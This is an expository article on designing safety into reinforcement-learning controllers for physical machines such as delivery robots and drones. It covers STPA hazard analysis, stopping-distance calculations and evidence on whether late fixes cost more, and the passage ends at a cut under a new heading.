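# Building safety and trustworthiness into the early design of machines controlled by reinforcement learning

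## Learned controllers in physical machines, and what safe and trustworthy mean for them

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include drones, warehouse robots, autonomous cars and the electricity grid. Engineers have traditionally written the control software by hand, but some now train it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. The machine must still not hurt people or damage property, but nobody writes the rules of a trained controller, so its makers can't ensure safety by writing them carefully. They have to rely on other decisions, about the hardware, the score, the simulator and the tests, which they can make early or late in development.

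### One machine and its loop

A small delivery robot is a box on wheels that carries a meal along a pavement. According to *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025), such robots have moved past small pilots into commercial food and parcel delivery. The robot's sensors measure the distance to kerbs, walls and people, and a computer turns those measurements into a speed for each wheel. The motors turn the wheels, and the robot's movement changes the next measurements. This loop repeats many times a second.

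NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a working group convened by the US standards institute, centres on this closed loop and adds timing to it. A measurement becomes less useful as it ages. A half-second delay would be an annoyance in an office program, but if a distance reading reaches the computer that late, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second is already 0.75 metres further on than the reading implies.

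*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated example of such a machine, a goods-delivery vehicle. The vehicle has three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring for the destination, one for obstacles and one for "unsafe zones" that could damage the cargo. At each time step, the controller receives 48 sensor readings and outputs two numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy, loses one per step whatever it does, and has to reach its destination before the energy runs out.

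### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

RL describes the robot's loop in standard terms. At time step $t$, the state $s_t$ consists of the robot's position, its speed and the people around it. The controller issues an action $a_t$, here a pair of wheel speeds. The state then changes to $s_{t+1}$, partly by chance, because pedestrians move unpredictably. The training program then computes a reward $r_t$, a single number that scores the step. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice, the policy works from sensor readings, which capture only part of the state and contain errors.

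The total reward over one run of the task is the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which amounts to

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all randomness in where the run starts, how the world responds, and what the policy does. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

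Training begins with a policy whose actions are close to random. The program runs the task, records which actions led to high or low return, and adjusts the policy to make the better actions more likely. It repeats this, often for millions of steps. Imrie and colleagues reward their vehicle for each reduction in its distance to the destination, and subtract 0.1 for every step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a hundred steps in an unsafe zone therefore lower the return as much as one collision, whether or not the team would endorse that trade-off.

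The formula contains only reward, so a danger that the reward leaves out has no effect on which policy scores highest. It also takes an average, so a policy that saves time on most trips but hits someone on a very few can still score highest.

### Training in simulation, and the trouble with reading a network

Reinforcement learning starts with a policy that acts at random and improves it by trial and error. On real hardware, each error may break the machine or injure a bystander. Simulation avoids this risk and runs much faster than the real world, so engineers do most of the training in software. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot whose navigation policy was trained in a purpose-built pavement simulator. The simulator generates random paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians around the robot and its handler, and the policy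 adjusts the robot's forward, sideways and turning speed.

Training in simulation leaves a gap between simulation and reality. Hamilton (2022), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes policies trained this way as "brittle", meaning they can break in situations unlike those in training, because the simulator leaves out much of the noise and nuance of the physical world. RL can still succeed in physical robots despite this gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey restricted to work with at least some real-world success, credits RL with neural networks (deep RL) for RL's most notable real-world results in robotics.

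Neural networks bring a second difficulty, which is that engineers can't tell what one will do by reading it. In hand-written control code, an engineer can find the line that stops the robot when something comes within half a metre and check that no other line overrides it. A trained network has no such line, because it is a long series of multiplications and additions whose coefficients were set by training. A modest network with 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs has about 79,000 coefficients, and whatever makes the robot stop for a child is spread across them. Imrie and colleagues call this the "black-box" nature of deep RL. Engineers can still test such a policy, and they can sometimes prove limited facts about it mathematically.

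### Loss, hazard and safety requirement

People have to state separately what counts as dangerous, because it cannot be read from the policy. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out safety engineering terms for doing this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for finding how control actions can become unsafe.

A **loss** is harm to something that the people with a stake in the system value. For the delivery robot: a pedestrian is injured.

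A **hazard** is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For the robot, a hazard is failing to keep a safe distance from people while it is moving. This doesn't always hurt someone, because the pedestrian may step aside. Defining hazards this way keeps designers focused on the robot, which they control, rather than on the pedestrian, whom they don't.

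A **safety requirement** is a testable statement of what the system must do or avoid so that the hazard does not arise. Leveson and Thomas call these "constraints" and write the first version by reversing the hazard statement, which here gives "the robot must keep a safe distance from people while it is moving". The team has to add numbers to make this testable. For instance, the robot must stay at least half a metre from any person whenever it moves faster than walking pace. Another requirement can cover the case where the first fails. If someone comes closer than that, the robot must detect it and slow down.

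Hazards are easy to misidentify. "The range sensor fails" is a cause of a hazard, and a team that starts from it will overlook the case where every sensor works and the policy steers the robot into someone. "The robot is on the pavement" could also precede an injury, but it isn't a useful state to prevent because the robot has to be there to do its job.

Requirements for a learned controller often contain probabilities. Imrie and colleagues require their vehicle to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The vehicle is a simulated example, and no operator would accept that collision rate among pedestrians. But the team set these thresholds before any policy existed, which let them judge the policy by something other than its return.

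### Four dimensions of trustworthiness

A controller that meets a safety requirement under one set of conditions may not meet it under others. Xu and colleagues divide the trustworthiness of an RL system into robustness, safety and generalisation.

A robust policy still performs acceptably under the worst disturbance within a stated range, such as a sensor misreading, a motor delivering less force than the computer asked for, or the robot weighing more than the simulated one. Safety, in this narrower technical sense, means that the policy keeps its costs, such as collisions or time spent too close to people, under a limit while it pursues reward. Xu and colleagues distinguish a limit that applies only to the finished policy from one that must also hold throughout training. The stricter limit matters most when some training takes place on the real machine. Generalisation is about how the policy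 performs in conditions it did not meet in training, such as a new city, another season, or a familiar kerb in unfamiliar rain.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) add transparency, meaning clarity, interpretability and auditability for the people who oversee the system. They acknowledge that transparency is interwoven with safety but list it separately to emphasize design around the human. There is a practical case for this, because a remote operator who cannot tell that the robot is stuck will take over too late, and an investigator without usable logs will not find out why the robot failed to stop.

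NIST uses a different list for trustworthiness: security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. An engineer and an RL researcher can therefore mean different things by the word. The boundaries between the four dimensions are also blurred, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a wet road could count as a disturbance because it changes friction, or as a new condition because the weather has changed. They also hypothesize that each dimension can reduce task performance, as when a cautious robot delivers fewer meals, but note that few researchers have studied how the dimensions relate.

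A controller can, however, satisfy one of these dimensions and fail another. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examined policies trained to maximise reward while keeping an expected cost under a limit. Many such policies stay within the limit in a simulator with perfect sensors, but they exceeded it when Liu and colleagues added small, carefully chosen errors to the sensor readings.

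Suppose the delivery robot earns more reward by driving faster, and driving faster brings it too close to people more often. Training will push the speed up until the expected cost reaches the limit, so the best permitted policy has no margin. Liu and colleagues prove this for a slightly enlarged class of policies, and only for the average over many runs. Any policy that earns more must exceed the limit, since otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. So a sensor error that makes the robot earn more reward also makes it unsafe, and someone who watched only the return would think the robot was performing well.

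In these experiments, an adversary used the policy's own estimates of future reward and cost to pick the most damaging sensor reading. Errors from a smeared lens aren't selected for the damage they do. The result is therefore good evidence that a policy can meet its limit in noise-free simulation with no margin, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary noise would make a robot exceed that limit.

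Imrie and colleagues' vehicle failed in a more everyday way. A verification team, separate from the developers, ran 500 trials with random starting positions. The vehicle reached its destination in 60.8% of them, averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions, which the team counted as a pass on all three requirements. The team also ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, both outside the requirements, while the collision rate of 7.6% was still acceptable. The drop in success is small enough to be chance in a sample of 250. The increase in time in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem, although the earlier pass on that requirement was also generous, because the maximum is 20 steps and many missions could have exceeded it even with an average of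 15.5.

### Three points at which safety can enter

A team's options for addressing such a weakness depend on the stage of the design. At the concept stage, the hardware and the task are still open. Before training, the team has fixed both but does not yet have a policy. After training, it also has a policy.

| Point in design | Already fixed | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept stage | Little beyond the purpose | Whether to use RL at all; the operating domain (which pavements, what weather, how near to people); weight and top speed; sensors and brakes; how much of the control the policy gets; the operator's role |
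| Before training | Hardware, task, operating domain | Reward and cost limits; which readings the policy receives and which actions it may issue; the simulator and the range of conditions in it; the training method; the tests and pass marks |
| After training | All of the above, and the policy's behaviour | Whether to release the policy; tighter limits on speed or routes; a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions; what the operator sees; whether to retrain |

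The ways to reduce a hazard differ from row to row. If a robot moves too close to people, a designer at the concept stage can make it lighter and slower, so that contact does less harm whatever the policy does. Before training, an engineer can penalise the policy for getting close to people and add sensor errors to the simulator. Once the policy exists, the team can add a component that brakes when someone is near, or keep the robot off crowded streets.

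The policy's share of control, in the first row, is easy to overlook. Imrie and colleagues point out that when a learned controller drives the whole vehicle, the safety requirements for the vehicle and the controller are largely the same. If the policy only steers and conventional software handles the brakes, some of the requirements apply to software that engineers can read.

Teams can also return to earlier decisions. After the failed trials near the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues recommend that the developers return to the plans for training and testing. Retraining reopens the decisions in the middle row, and the new policy must then go through all the tests again. New hardware reopens even earlier decisions. If the developers added a fourth ring of 16 sensors to that vehicle, they would have to change its 48-input policy network and retrain it before it could use the extra readings.

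## Why safety questions are put off, and whether delay makes them harder to settle

Developers of learned systems tend to leave safety until late, when fixing a problem may mean retraining a policy or adding sensors. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) note that engineers of autonomous vehicles have not followed a "safety by design" concept, unlike those in aerospace and rail. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write that people who build products around machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards. Both statements are judgements about a field rather than counts of projects.

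### Why teams wait

The best reason for waiting is that there is no policy to examine before training. Imrie and colleagues, for example, could discover their vehicle's weakness near obstacles only by testing the trained policy. This reason follows from how RL works and needs no survey to support it, but it justifies delaying only questions about how the policy behaves. A team can ask how heavy the robot should be, or what happens if it hits someone at full speed, without waiting for a policy.

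Engineers of conventional machines face a milder version of the problem, because many hazard analysis methods require a detailed design. In *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) say the primary barrier to early safety work is that existing analysis tools are weak in early concept development. They have some stake in that diagnosis, because they introduce a new technique as the remedy.

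Simulated crashes may also encourage delay, because each one only reduces the reward, and nobody has to repair anything or fill in an accident report. A team that treats thousands of simulated crashes a day as ordinary training data never has the one expensive crash that would draw its attention to pedestrians. Testing this argument would require comparing teams that train in simulation with teams that train on hardware.

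Benchmarks and demonstrations usually measure whether the machine did the task. In *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) say that RL frameworks for networks of connected devices, such as those in a smart home, do well at goals like saving energy but "often neglect critical aspects of safety and security". They don't say how many frameworks do this or show that benchmarks are the cause, and household devices are quite different from vehicles.

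Demonstrations are weak evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle collided in 5.4% of its missions from random starting positions. If missions are independent, the chance of ten missions in a row without a collision is $0.946^{10}$, or about 57%. A team could therefore film ten collision-free missions in a row and show them to an investor without hiding any failures.

The separation between safety specialists and designers is better documented, though mostly in older industries. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of a textbook by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, says that a separate group traditionally handles safety and that most engineering education barely covers it. In *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), Leveson gives an example from the 1950s, when the US was developing the Atlas and Titan missiles. Each designer was responsible for the reliability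 of one component, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole missile, so many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational.

The Atlas case shows the danger of having nobody in charge of safety, which is a different problem from having a separate safety team. Machine-learning companies may be closer to having nobody in charge. According to Hong and colleagues, responsibility for risks often falls to software developers or the people who create the models, who may lack safety expertise and find hazard analysis too slow for their development cycle. Their position paper bases these claims on earlier research and includes no survey of its own. It is also mainly about products outside traditional safety-critical fields, so it may apply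 better to a software company that has started building robots than to an established carmaker.

Some teams may regard safety work as preparation for certification (formal approval by an outside body). If its purpose is to produce a file for an assessor, it makes sense to wait until there is a finished product to describe. Leveson criticizes a related habit, in which engineers measure a design error "in order to convince someone that it will never cause an accident" when they could remove the error. In her textbook chapter, she adds that a safety engineer who only keeps a log of hazards has little effect on the people making design decisions. Both criticisms suggest that safety professionals recognize the pattern, but they don't establish how common it is, and neither concerns RL teams in particular.

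Ignorance of the supposed cost of delay is probably not a major reason that engineers put off safety questions. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, asked software professionals whether errors in requirements cost least to fix early and most to fix in production. The 16 practitioners whose answers they analysed gave a median score of 5 on a five-point scale, higher than for any of the ten other rules of thumb in the survey. Thirty researchers from the programme committees of two software-engineering conferences gave a median of 4. Both samples are small, and they cover software people rather than roboticists. Still, if engineers already believe that delay is expensive, telling them so again is unlikely to make them start on safety earlier.

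### The case for acting early

The argument for settling safety early has four premises: early choices restrict later ones, some hazards are visible while those choices are still open, the remedies still available later require more resources or work less well, and looking for hazards early uses fewer resources than it saves.

The first premise is close to obvious for hardware. Consider how far the pavement robot travels between the moment a person appears and the moment it stops. If its speed is $v$, the delay before braking is $t_d$ and its brakes slow it at a rate $a$, the distance is

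$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres during a half-second delay and another 0.75 metres while braking, if its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. It therefore needs 1.5 metres to stop. Suppose field tests then show that its sensors don't detect a child stepping out of a doorway until the child is one metre ahead. Retraining can't shorten the stopping distance at that speed. The team could cap the speed at about 1.1 metres per second, which would make each trip take about a third longer. It could train the policy to slow down near doorways, if the sensors can recognize them. Or it could fit better parts, but it would then probably have to retrain the policy because the robot would respond differently.

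At the concept stage, the same team could have chosen sensors with a delay of 0.1 seconds and brakes a third stronger, which give a stopping distance of about 0.7 metres. This might have raised the price of each robot, but nobody would have had to discard anything.

The premise is weaker for software, which can be easy to replace. Sifakis and Harel mention that manufacturers of autonomous vehicles can now update critical software over the air, which they describe as contrary to standard engineering practice. A speed cap is one such update, and a company could send it to every robot overnight.

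The doorway example also supports the second premise. The calculation needs only a speed, a delay, a braking rate and a detection distance, so an engineer can do it before anyone has written a reward function. Other hazards depend on what the policy learns to do, and an early calculation won't reveal them.

On the third premise, Leveson distinguishes between eliminating a hazard and adding protective equipment to control it when it occurs. She calls the second approach "usually more expensive and less effective", and says that how far a team can afford to eliminate a hazard depends on when the team identifies it. Leveson has decades of experience in accident investigation and system safety, but the article doesn't supply data for this view.

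The fourth premise is the hardest to check. The US Air Force's *System Safety Handbook* reports that the contractor's part of the safety programme for the F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years. That was less than a third of the price of one aircraft when the handbook was written, so preventing a single crash would have more than covered it. But the handbook also says that a specific assessment of the payoff is "difficult at best". Managers can add up the salaries of safety engineers but cannot identify the crashes that were prevented, which may be one more reason why they put the work off.

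### Where the 80% figure comes from

Advocates of early safety work often cite a figure for the share of safety decisions made at the start of a project, usually about 80%. Leveson writes that "70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety" are made during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design, but she names no source. Her range covers all three stages together, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that most of these decisions are made in the concept stage alone.

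Fleming and Leveson's slides for a 2015 systems-engineering conference, which accompanied their paper on concept development, give a more specific attribution. One slide divides a project's life into five stages (concept, requirements, design, build, operate) and carries the label "80% of Safety Decisions", credited to Frola and Miller, 1984. The label does not include the method used to count the decisions.

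The percentage of decisions made early depends on what counts as one decision. Letting a robot drive among pedestrians is one decision, and so is setting the penalty for a collision at 10 rather than 12. A team could raise or lower the percentage by splitting some decisions more finely than others. Even a high percentage doesn't show that the early decisions carry a large share of the risk or that they are hard to change later. If a team made 80% of its decisions early but could easily reverse all of them, getting them wrong would do little harm.

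The figure also dates from long before anyone trained controllers for pavement robots. RL adds many decisions that a 1984 project didn't face, such as which reward, simulator and range of simulated conditions to use, and a team can make these after fixing the hardware. The 80% is best read as an experienced guess about conventional systems, so an argument about learned controllers shouldn't rely on it.

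### Whether late fixes cost more

The claim that late fixes cost far more goes back to 1976, when the American software engineer Barry Boehm reported the effect. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains the curve that others have reproduced ever since, which is based on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For larger projects, it shows the cost of fixing an error growing about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. Boehm also had data suggesting a flatter curve for small projects.

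Menzies and colleagues followed the citations and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or his related work. They identified nine sources that used data from real projects, though several of these did not publish the underlying figures. A 2004 NASA report shows how repetition made the claim seem better supported than it was. The report lists nine entries as studies of the cost of errors, but Menzies and colleagues judged that only Boehm's book rested on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples. But the NASA report also added its own figures from five projects, which fit Boehm's steep curve, so there is some evidence for the effect, though less than its reputation suggests.

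Some projects, however, showed only a small increase in the effort needed to fix defects late. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. In a missile defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of fixes rose only slowly through implementation and testing. Boehm attributed that slow rise to a process that had removed architectural risks early. If he was right, early work can keep the cost of late fixes down, and someone who looked only at the late fixes would wrongly conclude that the early work was unnecessary.

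Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All used the Team Software Process, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed for planning and tracking work. Most were small, with a median team of six or seven people, and typically lasted a couple of months or less. They included banking systems, consumer applications, engineering design tools and some medical devices. Developers logged the phases in which each defect arose and was removed, and the time they spent. To estimate how long a fix took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed.

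The median times, in minutes, look nothing like a hundredfold rise:

| Where the error arose | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Menzies and colleagues counted a difference between two phases only if it passed a test at 99% confidence and was reasonably large. Only one case across all their comparisons met this standard. In that case, errors from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, when developers test each piece of code by itself, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review.

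The result is convincing evidence against the hundredfold claim as a universal law, but weaker evidence that delay doesn't make errors slower to fix. For requirements errors that survived until system testing, the middle half of fix times spanned 108 minutes, so the statistical test could easily miss a real doubling. The slow cases also suggest some increase, since the slowest tenth of fixes for requirements errors took at least 42 minutes at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing. These cases matter for safety because a serious hazard is unlikely to be a typical defect.

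The sample also limits the findings, as Menzies and colleagues discuss at length. Two of the projects were embedded systems, in which software runs inside a physical device. The data cover only work before delivery and don't separate dangerous defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation. The Team Software Process also puts a lot of effort into early reviews, and developers removed 44% of the defects before coding. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that promotes the process. Menzies and colleagues don't claim that their findings hold for projects that use other methods.

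### Why a robot may differ from a banking system

Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools and methods may have flattened Boehm's curve. Programmers in 1976 worked with punch cards, but today they can reorganize a large body of code in an afternoon and rerun the tests automatically. This is one of several hypotheses they offer; another is that delay makes problems harder to fix only in very large systems. They also grant that some early decisions may still be too expensive to reverse. Their example is an aircraft carrier, whose basic design is hard to change, although small teams can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays as long as the interfaces are clear.

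Some design decisions in a delivery robot are easier to reverse than others. Engineers can use version control to restore an earlier reward function, as they can with other software, but that doesn't help if the chassis is too heavy. If the company has already built 500 robots, changing the brakes requires 500 new sets and someone to fit them.

A programmer can often fix an error in ordinary code by changing a few lines, but retraining a policy can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle well, so the tests have to start again. Imrie and colleagues' two sets of trials totalled 750 missions, which is a modest computing job in simulation. On a real pavement, at ten minutes per mission with an attendant walking alongside, they would take 125 hours. If each retrained policy had an even chance of passing every test, the team would need two rounds on average, or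 250 hours.

On the other hand, retraining in simulation can run overnight unattended, which might make some late fixes cheaper than rewriting code by hand. The cost of changing a learned controller therefore probably rises in steps rather than along Boehm's smooth curve. Changing a penalty takes a minute before the first training run. Afterwards it also requires retraining and a round of tests, but the cost may then stay much the same for months. It rises again when tests move to the physical machine, and again when customers have the robots. This is an inference from how development works. Boehm's data came from conventional software of the 1970s, and the application areas that Menzies and colleagues list do not include learned controllers.

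### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

Even if late fixes are expensive, early analysis only helps with hazards that someone anticipates. Sifakis and Harel argue that existing risk analysis techniques are inadequate for autonomous systems because they depend on engineers analysing the causes of risk exhaustively and building in countermeasures at the design stage, which "does not seem realistic" given the complexity of the environment.

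Suppose a street has ten features that matter to a robot, such as the light, the surface and the number of people, and each can take five values. That gives 9,765,625 combinations, and simulating each for one minute would add up to more than 18 years of simulated time. A large computer cluster could manage that, but five more features would multiply the work by 3,125. The count also leaves out the order in which things happen, which often decides whether there is an accident.

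Accidents can also happen when every component behaves as specified. Leveson gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. The problem lay in how the sensors in the landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines, so a list of component failures would not have included it.

The objection is strongest against lists of causes. A hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense is a state of the machine, and a short list of such states can cover many causes. An engineer can easily write down "the descent engines shut down while the lander is still above the ground" without knowing about the leg sensors, though hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Early limits on weight and speed don't require a complete list of causes either, because they reduce the damage from a collision with a person, whether the cause is a dirty lens, a strange shadow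 or something no engineer has considered.

Sifakis and Harel describe a trend from countermeasures fixed at design time to run-time assurance, in which components check the system's behaviour while it operates. This reduces the need to foresee every situation, but early in the design, engineers must define what is unsafe and give the checking component sensors that can detect it and brakes that can act in time. Sifakis and Harel still see a role for design and favour a hybrid approach that combines machine learning with components engineered from explicit models.

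The other reply is that the first analysis doesn't have to be right. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes a process in which engineers analyse hazards throughout the design and use later results to revise earlier decisions. They repeat or update the analysis whenever the system or its surroundings change, or someone reuses a component elsewhere. The chapter stresses recording the assumptions behind each decision. If the designers of the pavement robot record that they assumed dry surfaces, an operator who wants to run it in winter knows which calculations to redo. Without such notes, finding out whether a change affects safety is "usually enormously expensive" and may mean repeating earlier work.

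Early safety analysis may also be getting cheaper. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help analyze an application that recommends hiking trails. They started from 145 possible losses to 20 groups of people, and the model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under two dollars. With human supervision, they merged these into 50. The list included useful entries, such as recommending a trail in hazardous conditions, but also the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing feature rather than a state that leads to harm. A team can now produce a long list quickly, but the list may still miss hazards, and a hiking application is much simpler than a machine that operates on a street.

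A team can revise its hazard analysis at any time, but this only partly answers the objection, because revising the analysis doesn't change the design decisions it was meant to inform. If engineers discover the doorway problem after building 500 robots, they can correct the analysis, but the robots will still have the wrong brakes.

### Freedom early, knowledge late

At the concept stage, then, a team can change almost anything but knows little about how the finished robot will behave. After training it knows much more and can change much less. A simple calculation shows when it pays to act before the knowledge arrives. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected hazard is real, $c_e$ the cost of dealing with it early, and $c_l$ the cost of dealing with it late, including any harm done before someone notices. Acting early costs $c_e$ whether or not the suspicion was right. Waiting costs $c_l$,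 but only if it was right. Acting early is therefore cheaper on average when

$$c_e < p\,c_l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{c_l}{c_e} > \frac{1}{p}$$

The dispute over Boehm's curve therefore has practical consequences. If late fixes cost 100 times as much as early ones, a team should act on any suspicion with more than a 1% chance of being right. If they cost three times as much, as in the one significant case that Menzies and colleagues found, the chance has to exceed a third. This calculation optimistically assumes that the early fix works and that waiting reveals whether the suspicion was right, but it shows why one rule about timing can't suit every decision. Changing the weight of the chassis or the position of the sensors costs far more late than early, so even a fairly speculative worry justifies some early spending. The size of a penalty in the reward can often be changed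 later for little extra cost, and the team will probably learn more from a first training run in simulation than from another month of discussion.

A team can also reduce the trade-off, at some expense. It can leave spare mounting points and computing capacity on the robot, so that adding a sensor later doesn't require a new chassis. Or it can gain some of the knowledge early by training a rough policy in simulation before the robot is built. The rough policy will differ from the final one, but if it keeps steering the simulated robot into a blind spot between two sensors, the engineers can move a sensor by editing a file.

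## Finding hazards before and after a policy exists

A team can work out much of what could go wrong before it has a policy. STPA, the method behind the earlier definitions of loss and hazard, organizes that work. Leveson and Thomas write that analysts can start it in early concept analysis. *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (Leveson, 2020) uses it to produce general safety requirements, which then help engineers design the system's architecture. Other hazards show up only when someone watches the trained controller fly, and a recent adaptation of STPA starts from those observations.

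### One avoidance command, step by step

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyse a simulated delivery drone, including its avoidance manoeuvre. They modelled the drone on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, and gave it a laser range finder (lidar), satellite positioning and motion sensors. It takes off from a pad, crosses open air, flies through a forest and delivers a package within half a metre of its target. It must fly no faster than 15 metres per second and stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

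An analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. For this drone, the losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The hazards are that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum gap, doesn't reach its destination, or doesn't recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The first hazard leads to two constraints: the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, something must detect this and prevent a collision. That gap is reasonable for a tree but too small for someone's face, and the constraints give no separate figure for people. A reviewer could point this out before anyone writes training code.

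The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) arranges it by authority, with operations management at the top, then human operators, automated controllers and physical processes. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. For the drone, the operator sends a destination, the policy sends motion commands to the motors, and the three kinds of sensor send readings back to the policy. The policy can be an empty box at this stage, and the diagram still shows that no sensor measures wind, so the policy can respond to a gust only after the gust has started to move the drone.

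The analyst then takes each command and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, split each one into the controller, the type, the command and the context. The context is essential, because moving left is neither safe nor unsafe until one knows where the tree is. There are four types, which the drone's command to move sideways around a tree illustrates:

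| Type | Unsafe version of the sideways command | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The policy keeps the drone flying straight at a tree | Too close to an obstacle |
| Provided | The policy commands a sharp sideways move with no obstacle ahead | Excessive manoeuvre without recovery |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy commands the move when the tree is already too near | Too close to an obstacle |
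| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy ends the move before the drone has cleared the tree | Too close to an obstacle |

The first three rows follow Senczyszyn and colleagues. They use the fourth for a command that is too weak, although that describes the command's strength rather than its duration.

"Too late" becomes useful once it has a number, and the number doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose the trunk is half a metre thick and the drone is 0.2 metres wide. A drone heading for the middle of the trunk must shift sideways by $y = 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.6$ metres to keep the required gap. If the command takes effect after a delay $t_d$ and the drone then accelerates sideways at a rate $a$, its forward speed $v$ meanwhile carries it a distance

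$$d = v\left(t_d + \sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}\right)$$

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this distance comes to 8.8 metres. A crosswind that reduces the sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared raises the distance to 11 metres. If the lidar detects trunks only 6 metres ahead, no policy can keep the gap at full speed with this kind of sideways move.

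After listing the unsafe commands, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each command could arise or why the machine might not carry out a good one. The drone's policy could command a turn too late because the lidar beam misses a thin branch, a reading arrives late, or training included no crosswinds. The policy could also command the turn on time, but the motors could respond slowly. This step has traditionally depended on the analyst's experience. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to guide beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps.

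Leveson and Thomas divide the method into these four steps. Qi and colleagues and Senczyszyn and colleagues count writing safety requirements as a fifth. Given the figures above, one requirement would be that the lidar must detect a half-metre trunk from at least 11 metres away, or the drone must fly more slowly. Another would be that the developers must include crosswinds in training. Engineers can trace each requirement back through a scenario and an unsafe command to a hazard, so one who later wants to fit a cheaper lidar can see what depends on its range.

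Most of this work needs no trained policy:

| Step | What the team can do without a policy | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | All of it | Nothing |
| Control structure | All of it, with the policy as a box | Nothing |
| Unsafe control actions | List them and the contexts in which they matter | Finding out which ones the policy commits, and how often |
| Loss scenarios | Causes in sensors, motors, timing and communication | Causes in what the policy has learned, beyond informed guesses |
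| Safety requirements | Limits on hardware, speed and timing; conditions to cover in training and tests | Limits that reflect the weaknesses of one particular policy |

According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found in all the comparisons, plus many more, and took much less time and money. This is harder to establish independently, because Leveson developed STPA and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations rather than setting out the data. Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Both descriptions could be accurate, since STPA could take less effort than a full set of fault trees but still more than a small robotics team will put in.

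### Analysing a learned wingman before building it

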